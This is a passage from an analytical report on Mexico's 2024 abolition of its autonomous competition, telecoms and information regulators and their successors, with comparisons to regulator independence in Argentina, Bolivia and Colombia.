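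The committees argued that the bodies repeated work that ministries already did, and Congress added a general ban on such overlaps to the constitution. The criticism has some force in telecoms, where a ministry made policy and IFT made rules, because those two jobs always overlap somewhat. It is weaker elsewhere. The committees' list of successors mostly assigns the abolished bodies' jobs to ministries as new tasks, which suggests the ministries were not already doing them. Telecoms now has three responsible bodies in place of IFT. TVyVideo reported that IFT objected to this division before the Senate's amendment became law.

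Closeness to government may still have advantages. The law firm Greenberg Traurig suggests in its *Outlook 2026* that a competition authority that is politically integrated but technically independent might respond more strongly to anticompetitive conduct. An authority backed by a minister may get cooperation from other agencies that COFECE had to request by letter. The case is harder when another part of the government engages in the anticompetitive conduct.

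The Senate committees' report summarised the Chamber of Deputies' argument that the bodies had favoured the economic and political interests of privileged groups over the demands of society. Regulatory capture is a familiar problem, and people did move between Mexican regulators and the firms they supervised. But the report doesn't name a company, a ruling or a commissioner, or explain why a ministry would be harder to capture. Powerful companies had often escaped the decisions of the ministry offices that COFECE and IFT replaced.

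**Legitimacy.** The deputies wrote that autonomous bodies came from a "liberal model" that put them on a level with the traditional branches of government, and that the reform would strengthen those branches. Their underlying complaint was that nobody had elected the commissioners. In support, they surveyed other constitutions, which mostly give autonomy to central banks, electoral commissions and ombudsmen, and concluded that Mexico's was unusual.

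They were right that very few countries put a competition authority in the constitution. But the survey counts constitutional rank, and most independent regulators in the world rest on ordinary laws (in Europe, with EU law behind them). The rarity of Mexico's constitutional protection therefore doesn't show that other countries leave these decisions to ministers.

Critics objected mainly to the consequences of abolition. International IDEA's *Transparency watchdog and other autonomous bodies are abolished* (2024), a note by an intergovernmental organisation that monitors democracy, summarises their objections: weaker checks on government, less accountable officials, and less protection for access to information and privacy. The coalition answered that the functions survive and only the offices disappear. This is legally true for most of the seven, but a function such as ruling on a state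 company's merger changes when the person who performs it reports to the company's owner.

### Is a majority entitled to abolish an expert body?

Even if the government's claims about cost and capture were all wrong, it could argue that voters are entitled to make mistakes about regulators, as they are about taxes, and that a two-thirds majority is as much consent as any constitution requires. Congress created COFECE and IFT by constitutional amendment in 2013 and abolished them the same way in 2024, so it is hard to accept the first vote as legitimate but not the second.

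Voters also had notice. López Obrador published the bill in February, four months before the election, as part of a package of constitutional reforms known as Plan C, and a newly elected Chamber adopted it in November. The 1824 constitution required an election between the proposal and adoption of a constitutional reform. Such a rule would not have saved these regulators, but it may still be worth having, since the next hostile majority may not announce its plans so early.

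An election bundles hundreds of questions, which weakens the claim that voters gave Sheinbaum a mandate to abolish the regulators. Somebody who voted for her because of pensions or the minimum wage expressed no view on who should allocate radio spectrum. But the same objection applies equally to the 2013 amendment, which the parties agreed in the Pact for Mexico after an election in which few people can have been voting about telecoms regulators.

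A better objection is that the coalition won two thirds of the seats without two thirds of the vote. Two-thirds rules exist so that one side cannot change the constitution alone. In 2013 four parties backed the telecoms amendment. In 2024 a coalition with 55 per cent of the vote amended the constitution with almost no help from other parties, because the electoral system had given it 73 per cent of the seats in the Chamber. With seats in proportion to votes, it would have had about 275 deputies, enough to pass any ordinary law but 59 short of the number needed to amend the constitution in a full Chamber. The coalition did follow the rules, and the Chamber's composition was lawful.

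An elected government can set competition policy through legislation without abolishing the competition authority, as Mexico's did with the 2021 electricity law, which survived COFECE's challenge. In 2024 the coalition gained influence over individual decisions, such as which merger to block and which broadcaster keeps its licence. The democratic argument for political control is strong for general policy, where the majority mostly had its way already, but weaker for individual cases, which most democracies want kept at some distance from politicians.

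The government can answer that the line between technical and political decisions is not so clear. COFECE could order companies to sell assets and IFT could write rules for a whole market, and both powers involve choices about who gains and who loses. Defenders of independent regulators tend to call such choices technical when they are partly political. Requiring a regulator to publish its reasons and submit to judicial review helps, but its decisions still involve value judgements.

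How well elections can check a majority that takes over a regulator's work probably depends on the function. Voters who see their electricity bills rise can punish a majority that has taken over tariffs. Elections are a weaker check when the majority takes over something that affects voters' ability to punish it, such as public access to government records or the licences of television stations. IFT did both kinds of work. Its tariff and interconnection rules were ordinary economic policy, but the amendment that abolished it also gave the executive the power to grant and revoke broadcasting concessions. The case against abolition is strongest for those concessions, and the public debate about cost and bureaucracy hardly addressed it.

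### The CNA's first year

The CNA has so far resembled COFECE more than critics expected. Its chair, Andrea Marván Saltiel, had chaired COFECE, and other experienced officials stayed in key roles. Loubet Mezquita and Fuentes Andersson (2026), in *Mexico’s new competition authority after the 2025 reforms*, call the evidence after ten months "mixed but not discouraging".

Congress expanded the CNA's powers by sharply raising fines and lowering the thresholds above which mergers need approval. The new law also halved the basic period for deciding a merger to 30 working days, with 20 more for complex cases. The CNA therefore has more mergers to review and less time to decide each one, although the statutory clock starts only when it accepts a filing as complete. Reviews have nevertheless become longer in practice. Palacios, Ramírez and Rodríguez (2026) report in *Antitrust Insights from the CNA’s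 First Six Months* that in the period to April 2026 the CNA took an average of 32.1 working days to accept a filing and another 32 to decide it, compared with 29 and 18 in 2025.

They find the CNA's rulings still technical. The judgement carries some weight, since the lead author is Alejandra Palacios, who chaired COFECE from 2013 to 2021 and whose resignation cost it the fifth vote. Palacios now advises companies that appear before the CNA, which is a reason for tact as well as a source of knowledge. The main cases have been conventional ones:

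- penalties for exclusive contracts in medical oxygen
- measures against similar arrangements in the corn flour market
- an examination of the conditions that mobile operating systems impose on phone makers
- a class action against liquefied gas companies, filed in April 2026, for about US$773 million

The class action follows a price-fixing decision from 2022, so the CNA is continuing COFECE's work as well as doing its own. COFECE filed the country's first such action, against pharmaceutical companies, in early 2025, months after Congress voted to abolish it.

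Two developments point the other way. Sheinbaum has publicly praised the benefits of certain mergers while the CNA was still reviewing them. Because the CNA sits under the Economy Ministry, its officials could act on such comments without being ordered to, and if a merger is approved, outsiders will not know whether the comments mattered. The CNA's language has also moved closer to the government's. Its chair speaks of "social commitment" alongside technical rigour, and it cited redistributive effects that would benefit small businesses and consumers in its corn flour decision. Palacios and colleagues leave open whether this will change how the CNA analyses cases.

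Limited resources may constrain the CNA sooner. Loubet Mezquita and Fuentes Andersson report that it has fewer staff overall, although its merger team grew from 35 to 45 people, while it has taken over IFT's competition cases. Filing fees are now its main source of money. Since December 2025 they have ranged from about US$46,000 to about US$317,000, compared with a flat US$13,000 before. An authority that earns its own income is harder to weaken through budget cuts, as long as the government lets it spend the money, which Brazil's agencies cannot count on.

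If the president leaves seats empty again, the CNA cannot sue as COFECE did. COFECE obtained its 2022 judgment through a type of lawsuit open to constitutional autonomous bodies, and neither successor has that status.

### The CRT and the trade review

The CRT began with less protection and less goodwill than the IFT. Convergencia Latina's *Three months into the CRT* (2026) describes distrust among regulated companies, opposition politicians and the United States. The president nominates the CRT's members and the Senate confirms them by simple majority, or 65 votes when all senators attend. Because candidates no longer face the exam and two-thirds vote that the IFT's did, the governing coalition can fill the board on its own.

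IFT wrote its own internal statute, but Access Partnership's *Telecommunications in Mexico* (2025) reports that Sheinbaum published the CRT's internal regulations in November 2025. A decree on ATDT, the agency that houses the CRT, had already concentrated telecoms policy there, according to Access Partnership's *Mexico keeps reforming digital and telecoms governance*. The same small part of government therefore decides telecoms policy and how the regulator that applies it works.

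The CRT's record is thin after a year. El Financiero's *1 año de la CRT* (2026), an opinion article by Rolando Guevara Martínez, lists its main activities. The spectrum auctions for fixed links and industrial networks were still at the consultation stage in October 2026. The most visible result was a government security programme that links each mobile line to an identified owner. By 5 October the CRT had registered 91.9 million lines, or 76.5 per cent of the projected total. Guevara Martínez asks for evidence that the register reduces fraud and extortion, and for its personal data to be protected.

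The CRT and CNA have also started a joint review of the special rules for the two dominant companies, América Móvil in telecoms and Televisa in broadcasting, as Mexico Business News' *CRT, CNA Launch Joint Review of Telecom Market Dominance* reports. This review will be a more informative test of independence than the registration of phone lines, which can't show whether a regulator is independent because the government wanted it done. IFT's job included standing up to both companies, and a decision to loosen their obligations would need better reasons than a decision to keep them.

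The question remains open in the trade review. In June 2026, Mexico News Daily's *OECD cuts Mexico’s 2026 growth forecast but sees a brighter 2027* quoted an OECD economist, González, who expected the uncertainty to hurt investment, especially if the three countries moved to annual reviews. He also named two domestic causes, the 2024 judicial reform and the disappearance of the autonomous agencies. Credible commitment theory describes this mechanism, though nobody can separate the effect of losing the agencies from that of the judicial reform or American tariffs.

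### The OECD's assessment

On 5 November 2026 the OECD (2026) published its *Digital Economy and Society Outlook*, a broad survey that includes a passage on Mexico. According to El Economista's *OCDE enmarca el adiós del IFT y llegada de CRT* (2026), the OECD called the replacement of the IFT by the CRT one of the most significant changes in the structure of regulators among its members. This is more measured than the headlines the passage drew about the most drastic regulatory turn since 2023. The OECD also noted that the 2013 reform had adopted 28 of its 31 recommendations on telecoms competition, and that its 2021 recommendation on broadband lists a regulator's independence from policymakers as good practice.

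The OECD criticised the CRT's design. It did not evaluate the regulator's performance or conclude that competition or investment had fallen. About two thirds of member and candidate countries reported changes to their telecoms regulators' responsibilities over the same period, so change by itself is not unusual. EL CEO's *Desaparición del órgano autónomo de telecomunicaciones, el giro regulatorio más importante* (2026) mentions that Denmark moved communications duties into its digital government agency, which on paper resembles what Mexico did. But the Danish agency still has to meet EU rules on regulators' independence, while in Mexico the only protections are the USMCA and whatever Congress leaves in the statute.

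OECD economists Maravalle and Gonzalez-Pandiella (2026) wrote in *Unlocking Mexico's digital potential* that the CRT's reduced autonomy had raised concerns about how effective and credible oversight would be. They recommended a more transparent, merit-based way of choosing the CRT's members and an adequate budget, both of which Congress could provide by ordinary law. They did not ask Mexico to bring IFT back.

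## Why Mexico's information commission had few defenders

If weak public support leaves regulators exposed, as Yesilkagit and colleagues suspect, a body with organised defenders should be harder to abolish. Of the seven bodies that Congress abolished in 2024, the information commission, INAI, came closest to having such defenders. It settled disputes over access to government records and enforced data protection law. Journalists, campaigners and academics had supported it from the start, but Congress abolished it in the same vote as the other six.

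Michener, Nieto Morales and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons From the Dissolution of Mexico's Information Commission* that the commission's defenders were too narrow a group. Two of the four authors know the system from inside, one as a member of the Consultative Board of the commission (INAI) and the other as a transparency commissioner in Mexico City. The other two are foreign scholars who study the Mexican law, and INAI paid for them to speak at its events. Insiders can describe practices that no dataset records, such as local commissions sharing out jobs among ruling parties and their allies. Their criticism of INAI is also credible because they wanted it to survive.

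But people who spent years working for an institution may prefer to think that better decisions could have saved it. The journal accepted the essay one day after receiving it and published it as a practitioners' perspective, so outside review was probably light.

### Rulings that agencies could hardly appeal

The Grupo Oaxaca, a coalition of journalists, activists and academics, campaigned for Mexico's freedom of information law, which Congress passed in 2002. The commission grew stronger under a series of minority governments. Congress wrote the right to information into the constitution in 2007, made the commission a constitutional autonomous body in 2014, and in 2015 linked it with 32 state commissions in a national system. This growth fits the theory of political insurance, since a party that expects to lose office soon has good reason to want access to its successor's files.

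Anyone could ask a public body for a record and appeal to INAI if it refused. INAI's ruling bound the public body, which had almost no way to challenge it. Applicants who lost could still go to court, according to *El rediseño y la judicialización del derecho de acceso a la información* (2026), a study by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. INAI could impose fines, and its authority covered all three branches of government, states and municipalities, state companies, public trusts and political parties.

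The commission's rulings affected presidents from different parties. Under Peña Nieto, it ruled on cases involving a house that created a conflict of interest for the president, bribes from the Brazilian builder Odebrecht, and the laundering of more than US$340 million through contracts with public universities. In 2022, under López Obrador, it ordered the presidency to release contracts that the government had withheld on national security grounds. Other rulings helped journalists investigate Segalmex, the state food agency, where officials embezzled more than US$580 million.

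Michener and colleagues cite official statistics showing that public bodies resolved over 95 per cent of requests on time and refused only 2 per cent as restricted. INEGI's *Estadísticas a propósito del Día Internacional del Derecho de Acceso Universal* (2021) reports that 88.2 per cent of about 1.04 million requests were answered on time in 2019. Michener and colleagues don't date their figure, so the two may cover different years or institutions. Both figures mainly measure how punctual the agencies were. A better measure of INAI's own work is the outcome of appeals, about three in four of which applicants won.

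The system worked less well outside the federal government, where about 70 per cent of requests went. After a Mexico City metro accident killed 26 people in 2021, the public filed 1,807 requests about it, and the Morena officials who ran the city withheld the critical information even after the local commission intervened. By 2018 the law also required almost 8,500 organisations to publish information regularly, and one official asked the researchers who was looking at it.

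### How the government weakened INAI

López Obrador used most of the same methods against INAI as against the competition and telecoms regulators. INAI's budget fell by more than 25 per cent after inflation between 2018 and 2024, similar to IFT's loss of 24 per cent by 2023. But he attacked INAI more often. Michener and colleagues cite a count of 111 attacks at his morning press conferences between December 2018 and June 2024. Dussauge Laguna and colleagues counted 48 negative mentions of COFECE over nearly the same period, and 121 for all eight regulators they studied. The two counts may be based on different definitions of an attack, but the gap is large.

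Vacancies also did more damage at INAI than at COFECE, which lost only the powers that needed a fifth vote. INAI lost its quorum and could not issue decisions. The essay blames the president for refusing to appoint commissioners. The Supreme Court ordered INAI back to work and told the Senate to fill the seats, but the Senate kept delaying. López Obrador had obeyed the COFECE ruling quickly, perhaps because it required one person to sign a nomination, whereas no single senator is responsible when the Senate fails to act.

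The government also began to ignore the law that INAI enforced. In early 2023 López Obrador classified all data on infrastructure projects worth more than US$36.8 billion on national security grounds. The share of information requests that cabinet ministries answered fell during the pandemic, never recovered, and collapsed in early 2024. Michener and colleagues attribute the collapse to presidential instructions to stonewall. The press report they cite for such instructions dates from May 2023, months before the collapse, so other causes may have contributed.

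INAI was partly responsible for its lack of support. Its Consultative Board repeatedly warned of redundant posts and urged it to recruit on merit, because commissioners were using jobs for political gain. In 2023 and 2024, senior officials were caught up in scandals over corruption and mismanagement, and the governing coalition used the scandals against it.

The dispute over INAI continued after it closed. *INAI no era la mejor institución* (Martínez, 2026) reported that President Sheinbaum brought up corruption at INAI in August 2026 when asked about a new transparency decree. The same day, *Indagan a ex funcionarios del INAI por omisiones* (Navarrete Lezama, 2026) reported an investigation into former INAI officials. Adrián Alcalá Méndez, a former president of INAI, replied that the government had closed it for administrative reasons, not because of corruption (Mendoza, 2026, *Adrián Alcalá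 Méndez rechaza acusaciones de corrupción en el INAI*).

### The argument from social support

Michener and colleagues accept that a hostile supermajority is the simplest explanation for INAI's abolition, but they think INAI's weak support in society offers more useful lessons.

The first reason is that few people used the commission. By the end of 2016, only half of Mexico's urban population had heard of any transparency authority. The share of Mexicans who had filed a request fell from nearly 6 per cent in 2016 to 3.6 per cent in 2019. The share who have *ever* filed a request can't fall that fast, so the surveys probably measured recent use or differed in some other way. INEGI counted 822 requests per 100,000 inhabitants in 2019, so at most about one person in 120 filed a request that year.

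Second, the people who did use INAI were mostly professionals, such as journalists and organisations that monitor government. Research found that its rulings increasingly favoured such applicants. INAI had a budget of US$61.4 million in 2015 and spent some of it on an annual Transparency Week with foreign speakers, attended almost entirely by officials and experts. This made it easier for López Obrador to call INAI an expensive institution for the elite.

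Third, exposure rarely led to punishment. INAI could force the release of a fraudulent contract, but only prosecutors and courts could act on it. In 2004, 37.6 per cent of Mexicans surveyed trusted the courts to punish the guilty. In 2023, after two decades of transparency, 35.6 per cent did. Repeated scandals without convictions may even have made people more resigned to corruption. Under Peña Nieto, Congress set up a National Anticorruption System with INAI on its governing committee, but the system had little effect.

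INAI did try to reach a wider public. In 2018 it approved PlanDAI, a plan to teach people to use information requests to solve everyday problems. Residents of one neighbourhood in Nuevo León used them to get mosquito fumigation, which cut dengue cases. In the State of Mexico a community obtained more than 50 scholarships. Two women imprisoned in Jalisco won shorter sentences after learning how to get their legal documents. These success stories come from INAI itself. By 2022 the workshops had reached only 2,931 people, roughly one in 43,000 Mexicans. INAI then expanded the plan to 28 states before it stopped in 2024.

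More people benefited from INAI than filed requests. Millions read about the university contracts in the newspapers without filing one. But they may not have known that an INAI ruling made the stories possible, so they had little reason to defend INAI when the government attacked it.

### Would wider support have saved it?

The governing coalition abolished INAI after winning enough seats in 2024 to amend the constitution. Low public use cannot explain the timing, because INAI also had few users in 2016 and 2019 and survived both years.

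The vote is poor evidence about public support, because one bill abolished seven bodies that affected very different groups. COFECE mattered most directly to companies, CONEVAL's poverty figures concerned the poorest households, and Mejoredu worked with schools. Senators who wanted to save INAI had to vote to keep the other six as well, so the vote can't show whether a more popular INAI would have survived by itself.

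Public support could still have mattered because the Senate vote was so close. Polls of voters in the states of the senators who crossed over, or evidence of what those senators heard from constituents, would help show whether more support for the commission could have changed one vote.

The outcomes for each body's work varied, but they give little support to the idea that survival depended on having a wide public. Competition and telecoms kept separate authorities, probably in large part because foreign governments and companies could point to the USMCA. INAI's admirers abroad were mostly policy experts, who could criticise the abolition but had no treaty to invoke.

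The courts are a harder case for the social-support argument. They deal with far more people than INAI ever did, yet in September 2024 the same majority amended the constitution to have voters elect all judges. Defenders of the argument can reply that few Mexicans trusted the courts, and that people will not defend an institution merely because they have to use it.

Each state had its own commission, which offers another possible test of the hostile-majority explanation. Morales Canales (2026), in *¿Transparencia por decreto?*, counted only three still operating in August 2026, in the State of Mexico, Nuevo León and Chihuahua. Opposition parties govern Nuevo León and Chihuahua, which fits the explanation. But Morena governs the State of Mexico, and Guanajuato, governed by the opposition PAN, replaced its institute, as GlobalMedia's *Arranca operaciones “Transparencia para la Gente”* reported.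 The states are also a weak test because the federal reform requires all of them to change their systems, whichever party governs. The three remaining commissions may simply not have been replaced yet, and Morales Canales describes them as dying.

On this evidence, the supermajority explains the abolition. Lack of public support more plausibly explains how López Obrador was able to weaken INAI before then, when he lacked the votes to abolish it and had to rely on budget cuts, empty seats and secrecy. Broader support might have made each of these politically risky. But no poll or protest shows that voters would have punished him, and COFECE and IFT, which had even narrower constituencies, received similar treatment.

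### Who decides now

A March 2025 law split INAI's work among many bodies. Transparencia para el Pueblo ("Transparency for the People"), an agency inside the anti-corruption ministry, now hears appeals against the federal executive. Appeals against Congress go to its own comptrollers, those against the federal courts go to a disciplinary tribunal, and those against the remaining autonomous bodies go to internal control offices. Morales Canales counts 18 federal authorities and at least 288 in the states, and says they will decide whether to release information about their own bosses.

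The law also raised the number of grounds for secrecy from 13 to 17. Officials can now withhold information that might compromise "social peace", which the law doesn't define. They no longer have to show that secrecy on security grounds has a genuine purpose and a demonstrable effect. Applicants who lose before a state authority can generally appeal to the federal agency only if the case involves federal money. Otherwise they must go to court, which takes longer and usually requires a lawyer.

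ARTICLE 19 compared eight months on either side of the change, using the national platform that handles requests to all levels of government.

| Measure | August 2024 to March 2025 | April to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 582,415 | 451,082 |
| Requests dismissed | 1.29% | 3.62% |
| Requests refused in full as secret | 0.35% | 0.39% |
| Complaints | 31,416 | 14,319 |
| Complaints dismissed | 2,311 (7%) | 3,573 (25%) |

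Requests fell by nearly 23 per cent, and the share dismissed almost tripled. The share refused as secret barely changed, so the new grounds for secrecy had no visible effect in the first months. The fall in complaints is harder to interpret because the law suspended all appeals for 90 days, about a third of the second period. The suspension may also have inflated the share of complaints dismissed, because an authority with a backlog can reject a complaint on procedural grounds faster than it can rule on its merits.

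The platform's data are also unreliable. In a second set of its figures, complaints fell only from 33,927 to 24,677, and the site still displayed test categories in December 2025. The first period is a poor baseline because Congress voted to abolish INAI during that time and ministries were already answering fewer requests. ARTICLE 19 has a stake in the comparison because it is challenging the law in court, but it also reports the figures that weaken its case.

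The clearest results come from Congress. El Universal's *Sin Inai, el Congreso batea a ciudadanos en transparencia* (2026) found that the two chambers' comptrollers had handled 275 appeals without any ruling in the applicant's favour, though they ordered a change to the original answer in one case. Vanguardia's *Sin INAI, el Congreso batea a los ciudadanos* (2026) reports 125 resolved cases, with no answer revoked. Under INAI, applicants had won about three in four appeals.

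The contrast may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Of the 56 appeals that the Senate had resolved by July 2026, it closed 25 because the office concerned supplied more information during the appeal, so some applicants may have got what they wanted. The number of appeals is also in dispute. The Senate reports 84 in just over a year, whereas *Llueven quejas al Senado por opaco* (Robles de la Rosa, 2026) reports 1,204 in the first quarter of 2026 alone. These cannot be counts of the same thing, and there is no longer a national commission to reconcile them.

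The executive has published no comparable record of rulings. Olivera reported for NotiPress that INAI received 17,909 appeals between 1 January and 23 October 2024, 6.3 per cent more than in the same period of 2023, and was resolving about 420 complaints a week against federal institutions. The best single measure of whether Transparencia para el Pueblo rules against its own government would be a similar count of its appeals, with the share that applicants won. In Zacatecas, at least 358 appeals were pending a year after the state lost its own commission, according to GlobalMedia's *Zacatecas encabeza quejas por falta de acceso a la información*.

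The ministry says the new agency costs 52 per cent of what INAI did and has saved a billion pesos over two years (Canchola 2026, *Anticorrupción presume ahorros con nuevo organismo de transparencia*). This is plausible for the agency alone. INEGI's *Censo Nacional de Transparencia, Acceso a la Información Pública* (2024) implies that INAI spent about 974 million pesos in 2022, and saving 48 per cent of that for two years would come to about 935 million. But the comparison leaves out what other authorities spend on the appeals they inherited from INAI.

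Placing transparency inside the anti-corruption ministry could also solve the problem of wrongdoing being exposed but not punished, because the same ministry can now investigate what a request reveals. Early figures don't show this happening. Periódico Zócalo's *Caen 39.5% denuncias contra funcionarios federales* reports that complaints against federal officials fell by 39.5 per cent from 2024, and that investigations and sanctions also fell. Complaints may have fallen because officials are behaving better or because fewer people are finding out what they do.

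Data protection law is still enforced against private organisations. In July 2026 the ministry fined the Mexican football federation 42.8 million pesos over Fan ID, its registration system for supporters (Sustaita, 2026, *Sancionan a FMF con 42 mdp por mal manejo de datos*). The federation collected photographs of fans without telling them that the data were sensitive, and asked for consent with a tick box where the law requires a signature or equivalent proof. The ministry's independence will matter more when a complaint concerns the government's own databases, such as the new register of mobile phone lines.

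In August 2026 Sheinbaum ordered federal bodies to publish procurement data monthly instead of quarterly, and to include subsidiaries of Pemex and CFE. Morales Canales welcomes the decree but notes that officials can still cite national security to withhold contracts for the more than 2,800 public works run by the armed forces. A president can also reverse such a decree. INAI could require the government to release records that the president wanted to keep secret. Morales Canales thinks restoring a strong right to information would take another law and therefore another Congress.

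## Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil and Colombia: other ways regulators lost or kept independence

Mexico's governing coalition had to amend the constitution to abolish COFECE and IFT. The utility regulators of Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil and Colombia were based on ordinary laws. Fewer actors can veto a change to an ordinary law, so one might expect these regulators to lose their independence more easily. Those in Argentina and Bolivia did, but those in Brazil and Colombia have outlived Mexico's constitutional bodies, even though presidents there also tried to control them. Most of these presidents used decrees and appointments, which don't require a majority in Congress.

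### Argentina: administrators in place of a board

When Argentina sold its state energy companies in 1992, Congress created one regulator for electricity, ENRE, and another for gas, ENARGAS. Each had a five-member board with staggered five-year terms, and the president had to give Congress reasons before removing a member. These rules protected individual members but did little to stop governments from replacing the whole board with one administrator of their choosing, known as an *interventor*.

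Néstor Kirchner's left-wing government put an interventor in charge of ENARGAS in 2007, and further decrees extended the intervention for years. The centre-right president Mauricio Macri later restored boards chosen by competition. Roitman, who wrote the essay on "antifragile" regulators with Ferro, chaired ENARGAS under Macri. In December 2019 a new Peronist president, Alberto Fernández, obtained an emergency law that let the government hold down energy tariffs and put interventors in both regulators for one year. They took over in March 2020, and Fernández extended their mandate by decree until the end of his presidency.

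Fernández's successor, the libertarian Javier Milei, did not bring the boards back, although he wanted private investment in energy. He declared an energy emergency by decree in December 2023 and kept the regulators under interventors. According to Boletín Oficial (2025), Argentina's official gazette, he extended the emergency in November 2024 and again in May 2025. The second extension kept the interventors in place until 9 July 2026, or until a new merged regulator had a working board.

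The two governments wanted opposite things from ENARGAS. Fernández's interventors kept tight limits on tariffs. Carlos Casares, who ran the regulator for Milei from January 2024, listed its work over the next two years in a letter from ENARGAS (2026), starting with a transitional tariff adjustment for pipeline and distribution companies that was tied to investment obligations. Casares credited the adjustment with easing the companies' critical situation until a full five-year review. A gas company had good reason to prefer him to the previous interventor. But the next president could appoint another interventor to undo the increases, and a company deciding whether to build a pipeline has to allow for that.

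Congress did approve the merger, although Milei's party held only a small minority of seats. A wide-ranging economic law of 2024 created ENRGE, a single regulator for gas and electricity. In July 2025 the Government of Argentina (2025) issued Decree 452, which placed ENRGE within the Energy Secretariat and gave it 180 days, until 3 January 2026, to start work. According to the Bolsa de Comercio de Rosario, a commodities exchange, ENRGE has functional and budgetary autonomy on paper, and the executive appoints its five-member board. The government ran a competition for the board seats under rules set out in Secretaría de Energía's *Requisitos y condiciones para la presentación de antecedentes de los postulantes* (2025).

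El Cronista reported in January 2026 that ENRGE would open on 1 March, eight weeks late, and that Casares had resigned. Casares had applied to be ENRGE's president or vice-president, but the government chose Néstor Lamboglia, the interventor at ENRE. This selection process was a much weaker filter than the exam Mexico used for COFECE and IFT, because the government was filling posts for which its own administrators were competing, though Lamboglia may well have been the best candidate.

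Congress could have ended any of this, but opponents of the merger had few votes and weak tools. In *Proyecto de Declaración*, Chica Muñoz and Aubone (2025) asked the Chamber of Deputies to declare that it would welcome the repeal of Decree 452. Such a declaration is not binding, and the merger would have remained in law even if the decree had been repealed.

Ferro and Roitman relay a proposal that Congress should formally approve the appointment and removal of board members. That would have made no difference between 2020 and 2026, because an interventor is not a board member. A fixed time limit on an interventor's powers, renewable only by a vote of Congress, would help more. The 2019 law set a one-year limit but left presidents able to extend it by decree, and ENRE and ENARGAS went six years without a regular board.

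### Bolivia: closure by decree under a new constitution

Bolivia's regulators were called superintendencies, and those for utilities dated from a 1994 law. The president picked superintendents for fixed terms from shortlists that two thirds of the Senate had to approve. Evo Morales, leader of the Movement for Socialism (MAS), became president in 2006 after promising to end the privatisation model that the superintendencies were part of.

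Voters approved a new constitution on 25 January 2009, and Morales enacted it on 7 February. The same day he signed the Government of Bolivia's *Decreto Supremo N° 29894* (2009), which reorganised the executive on the grounds that a new constitution called for new institutions. It gave the superintendencies sixty days to close. On 9 April Morales signed a second decree, the Government of Bolivia's *Decreto Supremo N° 0071* (2009), to create successor bodies called authorities for supervision and social control. They cover six areas:

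- transport and telecommunications
- drinking water and sanitation
- electricity
- forests and land
- pensions
- companies

The government had a stronger democratic argument than Mexico's coalition, since voters had just approved the constitution directly. The second decree also cites an article of that constitution requiring "social control and participation" in the management of natural resources, a role the superintendencies had left to experts. But the government closed the superintendencies through the February decree, and a decree ranks below the laws that created them.

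The decree avoided the Senate, where opposition parties held more seats than MAS and a bill to abolish the superintendencies would have had trouble. The Constitutional Tribunal could not rule on the objection because its members had been resigning since 2007 and it had no quorum. These vacancies disabled the court that could have protected the regulators, whereas in Mexico vacancies weakened the regulators themselves.

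In Bolivia, the authorities that replaced the superintendencies answer to ministries. The change in who hears appeals may have mattered as much as the change of name. Companies had been able to take a dispute with one superintendent to a higher superintendency, but under the second decree (Government of Bolivia, 2009), the Economy Ministry was to take over the financial appeals still pending. A minister who hears appeals can overturn a regulator's decision without changing its budget or staff.

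Banking supervision changed least. According to ASFI's *Memoria Anual 2009*, the banking superintendency became ASFI on 7 May 2009 and gained responsibility for securities and insurance. The superintendency was one of the oldest regulators in the region, with roots in the Kemmerer missions of the 1920s. The government may have cared more about keeping depositors calm than about removing traces of neoliberalism. Mexico's coalition similarly left the central bank alone.

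MAS lost the presidency in 2025. The new government inherited authorities that a president had created by decree, and a president can reorganise them by decree where no later law has given them a firmer basis. A government that wanted independent regulators back would have to ask the legislature to create them.

### Colombia: a takeover of functions, stopped in two weeks

Colombia's energy and gas commission, CREG, and its water commission, CRA, date from 1994. CREG never had much formal independence, because ministers sit on it alongside its expert commissioners. Its main protection was that its power over tariffs came from Congress rather than the president. The constitution lets the president set general policies for running public utilities, and the president delegated that task to the commissions in 1994. But it leaves the tariff system to Congress, which passed a law giving the commissions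 the power to regulate tariffs.

On 16 February 2023 President Gustavo Petro issued *Decreto 227 de 2023* (Government of Colombia, 2023), which took back for three months the general functions delegated to the commissions. They could still decide individual cases but not write general rules. The legal argument for the decree was that whoever delegates a power can take it back at any time. Petro argued that the commissions put shareholders ahead of the public while household bills were rising, and both commissions accused him of overreach, as LatinNews reported.

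Two citizens, Julián David Solorza Martínez and Lucas Arboleda Henao, sued on 23 February in the Council of State (Consejo de Estado), the highest administrative court. On 2 March a single judge suspended the decree. The order, Consejo de Estado's *Auto que decreta medida cautelar de urgencia* (2023), gave two reasons:

1. The government had published the draft for two days, although the rules required fifteen unless it could justify less.
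2. The president could take back the powers he had delegated but not the ones Congress had given the commissions directly. Setting tariffs was one of the latter, and the judge concluded from the decree's text and officials' public statements that tariffs were its main target.

The government appealed, and on 16 June a panel of the Consejo de Estado (2023) upheld the suspension by two votes to one. It relied only on the short publication period and left the question of tariff powers to the final judgment. The argument that would stop any future president from taking over tariffs by decree is therefore supported only by one judge's provisional order. A president could meet the panel's objection by publishing the draft decree for fifteen days.

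The first draft of the decree had no end date. The government received seventeen sets of comments, many from energy companies and their associations, and accepted only the oil and gas association's request for a time limit, which was sent a day late and argued that investors would want certainty. The resulting three-month limit helped the plaintiffs. The panel calculated that ordinary proceedings would last until the end of July, well after the decree expired in May, so only an urgent order could have any effect.

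That order was useful because the Colombian court issued it within a week of the lawsuit, whereas COFECE had to wait almost a year. The plaintiffs also didn't need to be regulators or to show that the decree had harmed them.

The same court has also enforced the rule that commissioners must have technical experience, applying it to nominees of politically opposed governments. In February 2023 the Consejo de Estado (2023) annulled the appointment of Andrés Barreto, a former official of the right-wing president Iván Duque. In July 2024 the Consejo de Estado (2024) annulled the appointment of Omar Prías, whom Petro had appointed the previous November.

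These rulings kept unqualified people off CREG but left seats empty, and the government sometimes filled them with its own officials. The Government of Colombia's *Decreto 973 de 2023* (2023) records that an office head from the energy ministry had temporarily held a commissioner's post. By August 2025 the shortage had led claimants in a case published by Camacol, the construction industry's association, to ask a court to order the government to appoint commissioners. A strict experience rule, like Mexico's exam, can make leaving a seat empty more attractive to a president.

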